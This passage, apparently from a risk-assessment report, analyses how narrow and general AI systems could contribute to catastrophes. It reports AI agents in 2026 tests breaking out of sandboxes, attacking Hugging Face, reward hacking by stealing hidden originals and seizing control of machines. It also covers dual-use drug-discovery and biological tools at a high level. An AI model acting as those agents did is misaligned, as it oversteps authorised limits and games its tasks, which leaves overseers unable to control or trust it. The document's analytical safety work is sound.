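AISI's case is different because AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to avoid contacting real people, and it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that agents ignore limits, but it is good evidence that an assessor can't assume agents will infer unstated limits.

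### What 10 runs out of 122 can tell us

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way of estimating the range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.082 and *n* = 122, this gives a range from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

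The calculation treats the runs as independent trials with the same chance of trouble, but the rate differed among the seven models AISI tested. Trouble occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. The pooled figure therefore doesn't describe any particular model. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

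The rate also depends on which agents we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its experiments. If the number was 20,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 that had been on the agents' message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

These percentages don't transfer to ordinary use. AISI gave its agents a hacking challenge and open internet access, with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests) switched off. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to repair a web page creates none of these conditions. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, and it warns that it doesn't know how likely the behaviour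 is elsewhere.

### The sceptical reading

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that people have read far too much into the incidents. Its two writers claim no special expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of technology from apocalyptic claims about it. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents applied what they had learned when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards off. The writers find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and they worry more about what people will do with these tools.

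OpenAI's findings support much of this. One agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

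But a tactic learned in training can still be harmful. The agents had learned to probe their surroundings on other kinds of task, and then did so in a cyber test. A route planner whose training rewarded cheating could cheat only at finding routes, but a general-purpose model can cheat on whatever task it gets next. That is why a narrow assignment may not contain it.

AISI reports that some of its agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly, so impossible tasks don't explain every case.

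The writers also claim that every prominent incident took place in a setting designed to test a model's limits. An earlier episode in OpenAI's technical report doesn't fit that description. In May 2026 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to attack an internal service to get internet access, but failed. The task had nothing to do with hacking, and OpenAI hadn't meant it to be impossible. Another agent, told to make a social media post show a certain time, gave itself full control of the test machine to change the time. But both cases come from training, so they don't contradict the claim about released products.

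METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the test. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

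So instructions and safeguards can make a very large difference without removing any ability. A hundredfold reduction would turn a rate of 5% into 1 in 2,000. That may be acceptable for an assistant that can only edit one folder, but perhaps not for thousands of copies with access to a utility's network. OpenAI ran this test on its own models and on the kind of task that had caused the trouble, so we don't know whether the reduction is as large for other models or tasks.

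The lack of incidents in released products is also weak evidence of safety if monitoring is poor. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. AISI discovered its own incident because general security software detected unusual traffic. A small firm whose coding assistant did something similar on a smaller scale might never find out.

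The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to a model that follows a request to make a weapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. This objection is partly valid against general talk of "human values". An assessor of a particular installation can avoid it by checking whether the system stayed within what its operator had authorised. METR could determine this for the Hugging Face attack without deciding what AI systems ought to value.

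### From leaving a test to causing a catastrophe

The incidents are strong evidence against the argument that a general-purpose agent can't do something because its job doesn't include it. OpenAI's agents could take the necessary actions, some of them only after breaking through controls, and their written reasoning shows that they represented the limits they were crossing.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents took some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, but nobody has reported deaths or physical damage. AISI found no real-world harm from its own case, where a human reviewer rejected the most serious attempt. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse. Breaking into a company's servers could be one step in a scenario like the midwinter power cut, but an assessor would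 still need evidence for the other steps.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in its technical report and a "warning shot" in its public summary. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an unusual combination of conditions can reveal a tendency that is normally hidden. A writer for the newsletter Big Technology similarly treats the attack as a glimpse of what such systems might do, but dismisses percentage estimates of extinction risk as guesswork.

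The utility can test its own coding assistant without settling that debate. It could build a disconnected copy of its network and give the assistant ordinary programming tasks there, including some it can't finish within its permissions. The copy would include a forbidden way to finish those tasks. Testers would count how often the assistant uses it, first with the vendor's instructions and filters and then without them.

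If a system misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehavior is below about 3/*n*. For 44 clean runs, the number AISI had for its five other models together, that limit is nearly 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the utility would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model.

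## Checking whether a narrow system is dangerous without generality

A system can also cause harm while doing its assigned task, as the molecule generator would if it proposed a poison. So finding that a system is narrow rules out only the scenarios that require a broad range of capabilities.

### The case that one dangerous ability is enough

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a November 2025 article in Transformer, argues that the debate over AGI distracts people from nearer threats. AGI is a high bar with no agreed definition, so people who doubt that it is coming tend to dismiss catastrophic risk too. But an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. The article also mentions damaging cyberattacks and help for amateurs building a radioactive "dirty bomb". Because AI progress is uneven, Transformer expects the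 first harms to whole societies to come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It accepts that loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, does depend on AGI.

This is a good argument against waiting for AGI before worrying, but a system can be general without being AGI. A system that helped an amateur build a dirty bomb would have to understand the amateur's questions and explain several subjects, which calls for a general-purpose model. GPT-4o, which Transformer cites for its extreme flattery of users, could also translate and write code. Of the article's main examples, only the hostile expert's biological model could easily be narrow.

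The danger of a narrow system depends on which steps remain after it produces its output, and on who can carry them out. A chemical formula, for example, can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the substance and uses it. Transformer compares these systems to a gun in the hands of a toddler, but a loaded gun needs only a pull of the trigger.

### A drug-discovery model with its criterion reversed

The best-known evidence comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. A Swiss government laboratory invited it to a conference on chemical and biological weapons to discuss how people might misuse its technology. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, by the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces part of the paper that he, Fabio Urbina and two colleagues published about the result in 2022.

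The company's software generates new molecules and normally penalizes them for predicted toxicity. The team changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers had spent decades using computers to design medicines, and they wrote that they had never thought of this misuse.

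The results were only predictions. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins felt uneasy about the work and decided not to refine the list or test any of its molecules. Some of the structures may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. If only one prediction in a hundred were right, the list would still contain 400 highly toxic molecules, but nobody has measured how many are right.

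Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

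*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of methods for designing cancer drugs, locates the hazard in how easily the team redirected the software, regardless of whether any particular molecule is toxic. The experiment is strong evidence against the argument from function, because software built to find medicines served the opposite purpose within hours. It is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Chemists have known about the older warfare agents for decades, so a lack of designs probably isn't what stopped most would-be attackers.

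For the molecule generator, an assessor should therefore find out who can change what it optimises. A customer with a copy of the program might be able to reverse a criterion, but one who can only send requests through the vendor's website may not. Urbina and his colleagues suggested access controls, including a waiting list that would let a vendor check users' credentials before giving them access.

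### Two routes to biological harm

Much of the research on how narrow AI could contribute to a catastrophe concerns biology, because a contagious disease, unlike a chemical weapon, can spread far beyond the original attack.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two ways AI could increase the danger. Large language models could explain existing knowledge to people without much training and help them when experiments fail, which would let more people attempt an attack. Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced for systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly help people who already have expertise. These tools could increase the worst harm anyone could cause, perhaps by enabling pathogens more destructive than natural ones.

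A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let *N* be the number of groups able to attempt an attack, *p* the chance that any one of them tries and succeeds, and *H* the harm from a success. The expected harm is then

*N* × *p* × *H*

Suppose a language model raises the number of groups able to cause harm from 10 to 20, and a specialised design tool doubles the harm a group can do if it uses the tool. Expected harm becomes four times as large if all 20 groups can use the tool, and three times as large if only the original 10 can. The danger from the tool therefore depends partly on whether the 10 new groups can operate it.

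Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative in 2023. Design tools have improved since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and producing a dangerous organism as separate achievements. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2, models that learn from DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. However, no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed experimentally that it works. A new genome isn't necessarily dangerous, since a virus would also have to multiply in people and pass between them to cause a pandemic.

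Biological tools also differ widely in how much concern they justify. RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 advanced tools, as described in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up), while the other 29 received neither rating. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators prioritise the abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Testing for these abilities is a better guide to the danger of a narrow system than measuring its breadth, and it also covers tools that the legal tests for general-purpose models leave out.

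Many of these tools are easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools assessors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, or make users keep a safety filter.

People with access to specialised tools still need the skill to choose a suitable one, prepare its inputs and interpret its output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that general-purpose agents may take over much of this work. They could make specialised tools usable by non-experts and also help experts combine tools into more advanced designs, so Sandbrink's two routes would no longer be separate. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center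 similarly attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, and regards lower barriers as the most immediate problem.

An assessor who examined the molecule generator and the coding assistant separately could miss this combined risk. The generator can't explain its results to a beginner, and the assistant may be poor at designing molecules. If the assistant can run the generator and interpret its results, the assessor has to test them together.

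### What a laboratory trial found

Whether general models widen the group of capable attackers depends on how much they help beginners with physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks between June and August 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

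The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). One more success in the language-model group would have made the rates almost identical.

With so few successes, the trial couldn't determine whether the models helped. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Given how rarely people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

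Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The language-model group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

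The participants' difficulties help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. The models often gave wrong answers in the task of analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

The trial's age makes it a limited guide to current risk. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Developers have since released much stronger models, including agents that can operate other software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models and beginners in that trial, so the effect could be larger with a 2026 agent or for a user with some training.

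The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The models also ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

Novices gained much more on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with the models also outscored experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert results. Chan and colleagues caution against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results, because the studies measure different things, but the contrast is consistent with their view that practical skill remains a substantial barrier.

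Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more alarmed, concluding in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Hong and colleagues measured whether users succeeded, which accurate guidance doesn't guarantee. But the beginners in their study were mostly undergraduates, and a determined attacker might have more training, more time and better help.

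### Narrow automation inside dangerous systems

Unlike the misuse of a design tool, an accident doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Some of the clearest examples involve single-purpose software that is far simpler than a modern AI model.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the reports were false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

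Oko couldn't plan an attack or model the effects of a war. Its error was dangerous because its reports went to a military command that planned to retaliate before incoming missiles landed. If its satellites had sent their data only to a weather office, the false alarm would have been a minor fault.

Even a fairly reliable alarm can be wrong most of the time when the event it detects is very rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the system always detects one, and it gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

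0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why connecting such an alarm directly to a launch system would be reckless.

Petrov could wait for more evidence, but software in financial markets often acts before anyone can check it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level. It recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, attributed a central role in the crash to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts for an investment company.

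The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, its sales target for the next minute rose from 900 to 4,500. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster while prices fell. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the decline.

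The selling program followed a simple rule and would have done no damage in a simulation. It contributed to a crash because it could place very large orders in a market full of other fast programs. Testing it alone would not have revealed how it interacted with those programs. The crash alarmed investors but was not a catastrophe, and it is only weak evidence that a similar failure could cause lasting economic collapse.

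Weapons are the most direct example, because the software's output can be an attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Israel's Harpy, for instance, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it and explodes. Recognising a radar signal is a narrow task. The same software connected to a map would only mark the radar's position, but when it controls an explosive, a misidentified signal can kill people.

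Human approval doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In March 2003, during the Iraq War, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Petrov, by contrast, had reasons to doubt his system's report and waited.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch a great many of them. If each weapon needed its own operator, an attack with 10,000 weapons would require 10,000 people. Autonomy removes that requirement, so the attack would depend mainly on manufacturing, transport and a decision to launch. Such an attack is plausible and wouldn't need a general-purpose model, but none on that scale has happened.

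### The parts that people supply

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, examined what could go wrong with advanced AI that was neither general nor an agent. He called his analysis very speculative. He considered whether a narrow system could become extremely good at manipulating people. This might be possible because developers could collect plenty of feedback and human psychology changes slowly. Governments and companies could use such a system to spread propaganda or influence particular politicians. He thought that AI-driven addiction could be a large public health problem but probably not a catastrophe.

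Ngo was less worried about a bug in a single system running an essential service, such as the electricity grid, and disrupting the whole service, because he expected people to distrust AI enough to take normal precautions. A commenter cited the flash crash as a reason for doubt, since fast interactions between trading systems had briefly defeated ordinary controls.

Ngo was more concerned that AI could help a small group hold power indefinitely. A dictator needs many people to watch the population and enforce orders, and some of them may refuse. Suppose a secret police force employs 100,000 people to read private messages. If software selected the 1% of messages most likely to be critical of the government, 1,000 people could read those. The software would need no goals of its own and no understanding of politics beyond that task. He also thought that advanced AI might make war between great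 powers more likely, for example by changing the balance between attack and defence.

One reply is that these systems need people to supply the intent and carry out the remaining steps. People must still decide to use surveillance software for persecution, and people must make the arrests. Chan and colleagues make a related point about biological tools, whose risk depends on the user's intentions, expertise and access to materials as well as on the AI. The reply is correct, and it matters because every additional human step gives the plan another chance to fail. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had a trained virologist and the will to kill but failed to produce a working biological weapon.

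This dependence on people protects us only when those people cannot or will not carry out the plan. A government may already have the laboratories, soldiers and police that a lone attacker lacks. In an accident, people may complete the harmful step without realising it, as the Patriot crew did. An assessor of a narrow system should list the people between its output and the harm, and note what each would have to know or do and whether each has enough time and authority to refuse.

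### Which catastrophes need generality

In the table, a system needs generality if it must perform several different kinds of tasks itself. The last column separates evidence that a mechanism works from evidence that it could cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

| Kind of catastrophe | Does the AI need generality? | What else must be present | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system evades control and attacks essential services | Yes | Autonomy, and access to networks and equipment | Moderate for some steps, after the July 2026 incidents; weak for the whole scenario |
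| Experts use a design tool to make a chemical weapon | No | Intent, chemical skill, materials and a way to use the weapon | Strong that people can redirect a tool; weak for mass deaths, since Urbina's team made and tested nothing |
| Experts use design tools to cause a pandemic | No | Intent, a skilled team and a laboratory | Moderate for biological design; weak for a new human pathogen |
| Novices use AI help to cause a pandemic | Usually, because they need help with many tasks | Intent, materials, a laboratory and practical skill | Strong for gains on computer-based tasks; mixed for laboratory work |
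| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | No | A connection to nuclear forces, and people or software that act on the alarm | Strong that false alarms happen; the 1983 case did not lead to a launch |
| Trading programs cause lasting economic collapse | No | Access to markets, and other programs that react quickly | Strong for a brief crash; weak for lasting collapse |
| Autonomous weapons cause mass deaths | No | Large numbers of weapons and a decision or error that launches them | Strong that targeting errors can kill; weak for attacks on a catastrophic scale |
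| A small group uses AI to hold power permanently | No, though generality could reduce the number of people it needs | Control of a state and enough people to enforce orders | Weak; the argument is mostly theoretical |

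## Tracing a catastrophic scenario and testing each step

An assessor can check a catastrophic scenario by splitting it into its necessary steps, working out who or what supplies each one, and testing the steps that depend on the AI system. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that few accounts describe, step by step, how today's systems could come to threaten humanity.

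### Splitting the story

Chin begins by dividing a scenario into three parts: a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with strong biological abilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Three parts are too few for testing, because nearly all the difficulty is in getting from the hazard to the event.

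Wang and colleagues use a longer "risk chain" for the same example. Someone forms a harmful intention and has an idea for a biological agent. They turn the idea into data, such as a genome, and make a live organism from the data. Then they grow it, test it and release it. Each stage has barriers, which may be physical (a laboratory), economic (the cost) or a matter of knowledge. AI can weaken these barriers by merging several stages into one, finding a substitute for a material that governments control, or making the work faster and cheaper.

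What each step requires can come from the AI system, a person, or existing infrastructure, which is easy to overlook. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the missiles and the plan to retaliate were already in place, so the software only had to produce a wrong report.

A step is necessary only if the scenario fails without it, so the assessor should look for other ways to reach the next one. Suppose an intruder in the scenario gets into a system by stealing an engineer's password. The intruder might also exploit a fault in the login page. If each method has a 10% chance of working and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The necessary step is getting in, and preventing password theft would only reduce the chance of that from 19% to 10%.

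### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, three RAND researchers applied this method to the most extreme outcome, human extinction, in the report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

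They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

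The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion, it would have to kill 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

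The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would be enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The report itself is more hedged than Vermeer's article, judging by the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The researchers could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, though they could not rule it out. They called the heating scenario a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

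In the team's analysis, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The goal of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep running once the people who maintain it were dead.

An AI that lacked any one of these abilities would fail. The study concerns general systems because persuading people, running factories and maintaining computers have little in common. The molecule generator might propose a potent greenhouse gas, but this would add little because chemists already know several.

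### Whether extinction is the right standard

The Breakthrough Journal essay that doubted the significance of the July 2026 incidents also criticises the RAND study. RAND dismissed the nuclear scenario because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, even though a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The essay argues that nobody should judge AI safety by whether a few people survive.

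This objection is right, and it changes which steps an assessor has to check. An AI system could cause a midwinter power cut that kills many thousands of people while pursuing an ordinary task, without having a goal of extinction or being able to survive without human maintainers. The scenario requires only the second and third items on RAND's list, and the third only until the power goes off and stays off. If an assessor clears a coding assistant of catastrophic risk because it lacks one of the four abilities, that ability may be one the scenario doesn't require.

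The essay also argues that RAND is inconsistent, because an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet should also be able to make more warheads. A partial answer is that chemical companies already make potent greenhouse gases in bulk, while warheads need enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from a few guarded sites. But the heating scenario also depends on hiding production on an enormous scale, and RAND's researchers didn't establish that an AI could do that.

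RAND's view of present nuclear risk is also conditional. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, RAND's report concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if governments put AI models into the chain of decisions or if a model gained unauthorised access. A government could therefore change the answer for this step by connecting an existing model to these systems, without anyone building a better one.

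*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone directly, because it could first take control and then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Its example of taking control is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered.

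The example shows that taking control can require killing far fewer people than extermination would. But the Netherlands surrendered to an army that could occupy and govern it, and the occupation ended within five years. An AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to keep control permanently. These requirements add steps to the scenario, and the Observatory concedes that its account of them is speculative. One reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, so an argument about taking control is about a different question.

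### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the steps that RAND left out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether people will build dangerous systems in the first place, and whether those systems will turn against them. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.
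2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

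Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If P(2 | 1) means the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, the probability of the whole chain is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

He estimated about 5% in 2021 and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. He describes the estimates as subjective and unstable, with good reason, because small changes to each premise's probability compound over a long chain. If one person assigns 61% to each of six premises and another assigns 68%, the first arrives at about 5% and the second at about 10%.

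The evidence for the steps is also uneven. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence that AI systems satisfy the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets. The agent went in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. But no such case had been catastrophic, and Hadshar found no public example of an AI system with misaligned goals seeking power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 come closer to power-seeking, since they took access that nobody had granted, but they did so to pass a test.

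Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on this risk. Most considered the evidence at least somewhat speculative, which carries some weight because none was a sceptic.

Neither Carlsmith's 5% nor his later 10% applies to a particular product, because four of his premises are partly about markets, governments or how people respond to early failures. But his first premise provides a useful check. The route planner makes plans of a kind but has no understanding of power over people. The molecule generator might outperform chemists at a task that brings power, but it doesn't plan or understand what power is for. Neither can be the system in Carlsmith's scenario, though the coding assistant might be, depending on how capable its model is.

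### The power cut and the three example systems

An assessor of a single product needs a smaller scenario than one about the fate of humanity. The table shows which of the five steps in the midwinter power cut each example system could carry out itself, and who or what else could carry them out.

| Step | Route planner | Molecule generator | Coding assistant that can run commands | Other suppliers |
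|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start on a course of action that leads to the power cut | No | No | Possible, through misuse or a badly specified task | An attacker |
| Enter the utility's office network | No | No | Possible, especially if it already works on the utility's machines | An attacker, or an administrator who grants access |
| Cross to the computers that control the grid | No | No | Depends on how the networks are connected | The utility, if it has connected them already |
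| Send commands that cut power to a large area | No | No | Depends on its knowledge of the control equipment | An attacker with engineering knowledge |
| Keep the power off for weeks | No | No | Uncertain, because engineers can intervene by hand | Damage to equipment that takes months to replace |

The number of deaths would then depend on the weather, how people heat their homes, and how long hospitals can run their generators. None of these factors comes from the AI, but they determine whether a power cut is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

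A system contributes to a scenario only if the scenario would be harder to carry out without it. The route planner contributes nothing to the power cut, because an attacker who used it to find the way to a substation could use a paper map just as well. The molecule generator also contributes nothing to the power cut, although it would supply an important step in a poisoning scenario.

The coding assistant needs a real investigation. Since the chain fails if any necessary step fails, it makes sense to begin with one that is easy to check and likely to fail, which here is the third step. If nothing connects the office network to the control computers, the assistant can't cross between them unless a person helps, perhaps by carrying over an infected memory stick. A network engineer may be able to check this in a day without testing the AI. A finding that the networks are separate holds only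 until somebody connects them, for example to make maintenance easier.

The last step, keeping the grid down for weeks while engineers try to restore it, is probably the hardest for an AI acting alone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the judgement that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Keeping a grid down would require most of these abilities, though on the scale of one utility rather than all of humanity. A human attacker could supply some of the persistence needed, so an assessor should trace the scenario twice, once with the AI acting alone and once with a hostile person directing it.

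### Why generality changes the arithmetic

After splitting a scenario into steps, it is tempting to estimate each one and multiply. If each of the five steps has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Independence means that learning the result of one step tells us nothing about the others. That might be roughly true if five unrelated programs each had to malfunction in the same week.

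It is much less plausible for a single general-purpose model. The skill that gets it through one step, such as working out how an unfamiliar computer system behaves, may help with all the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has this broad ability. With it, each step is 50% likely to succeed, independently of the rest. Without it, every step is impossible. Each step still has an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, but the chance of all five is now

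0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.00625

That is about 0.6%, or 1 in 160, which is 625 times the earlier figure. Nobody has measured these numbers for any real system. They only illustrate how much the assumption of independence can matter.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are. In this example, the first step has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, the model must have the broad ability, so each of the other four steps has a 50% chance. The product is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, which is again 0.00625. Using 10% for all five steps would be a mistake because it ignores the evidence from the first step that the model has the broad ability.

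| Illustrative result | Independent steps | One broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each step, taken alone | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of all five | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| Chance of the other four once the first has succeeded | 0.01% | 6% |
| Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds | 0.1% | 19% |

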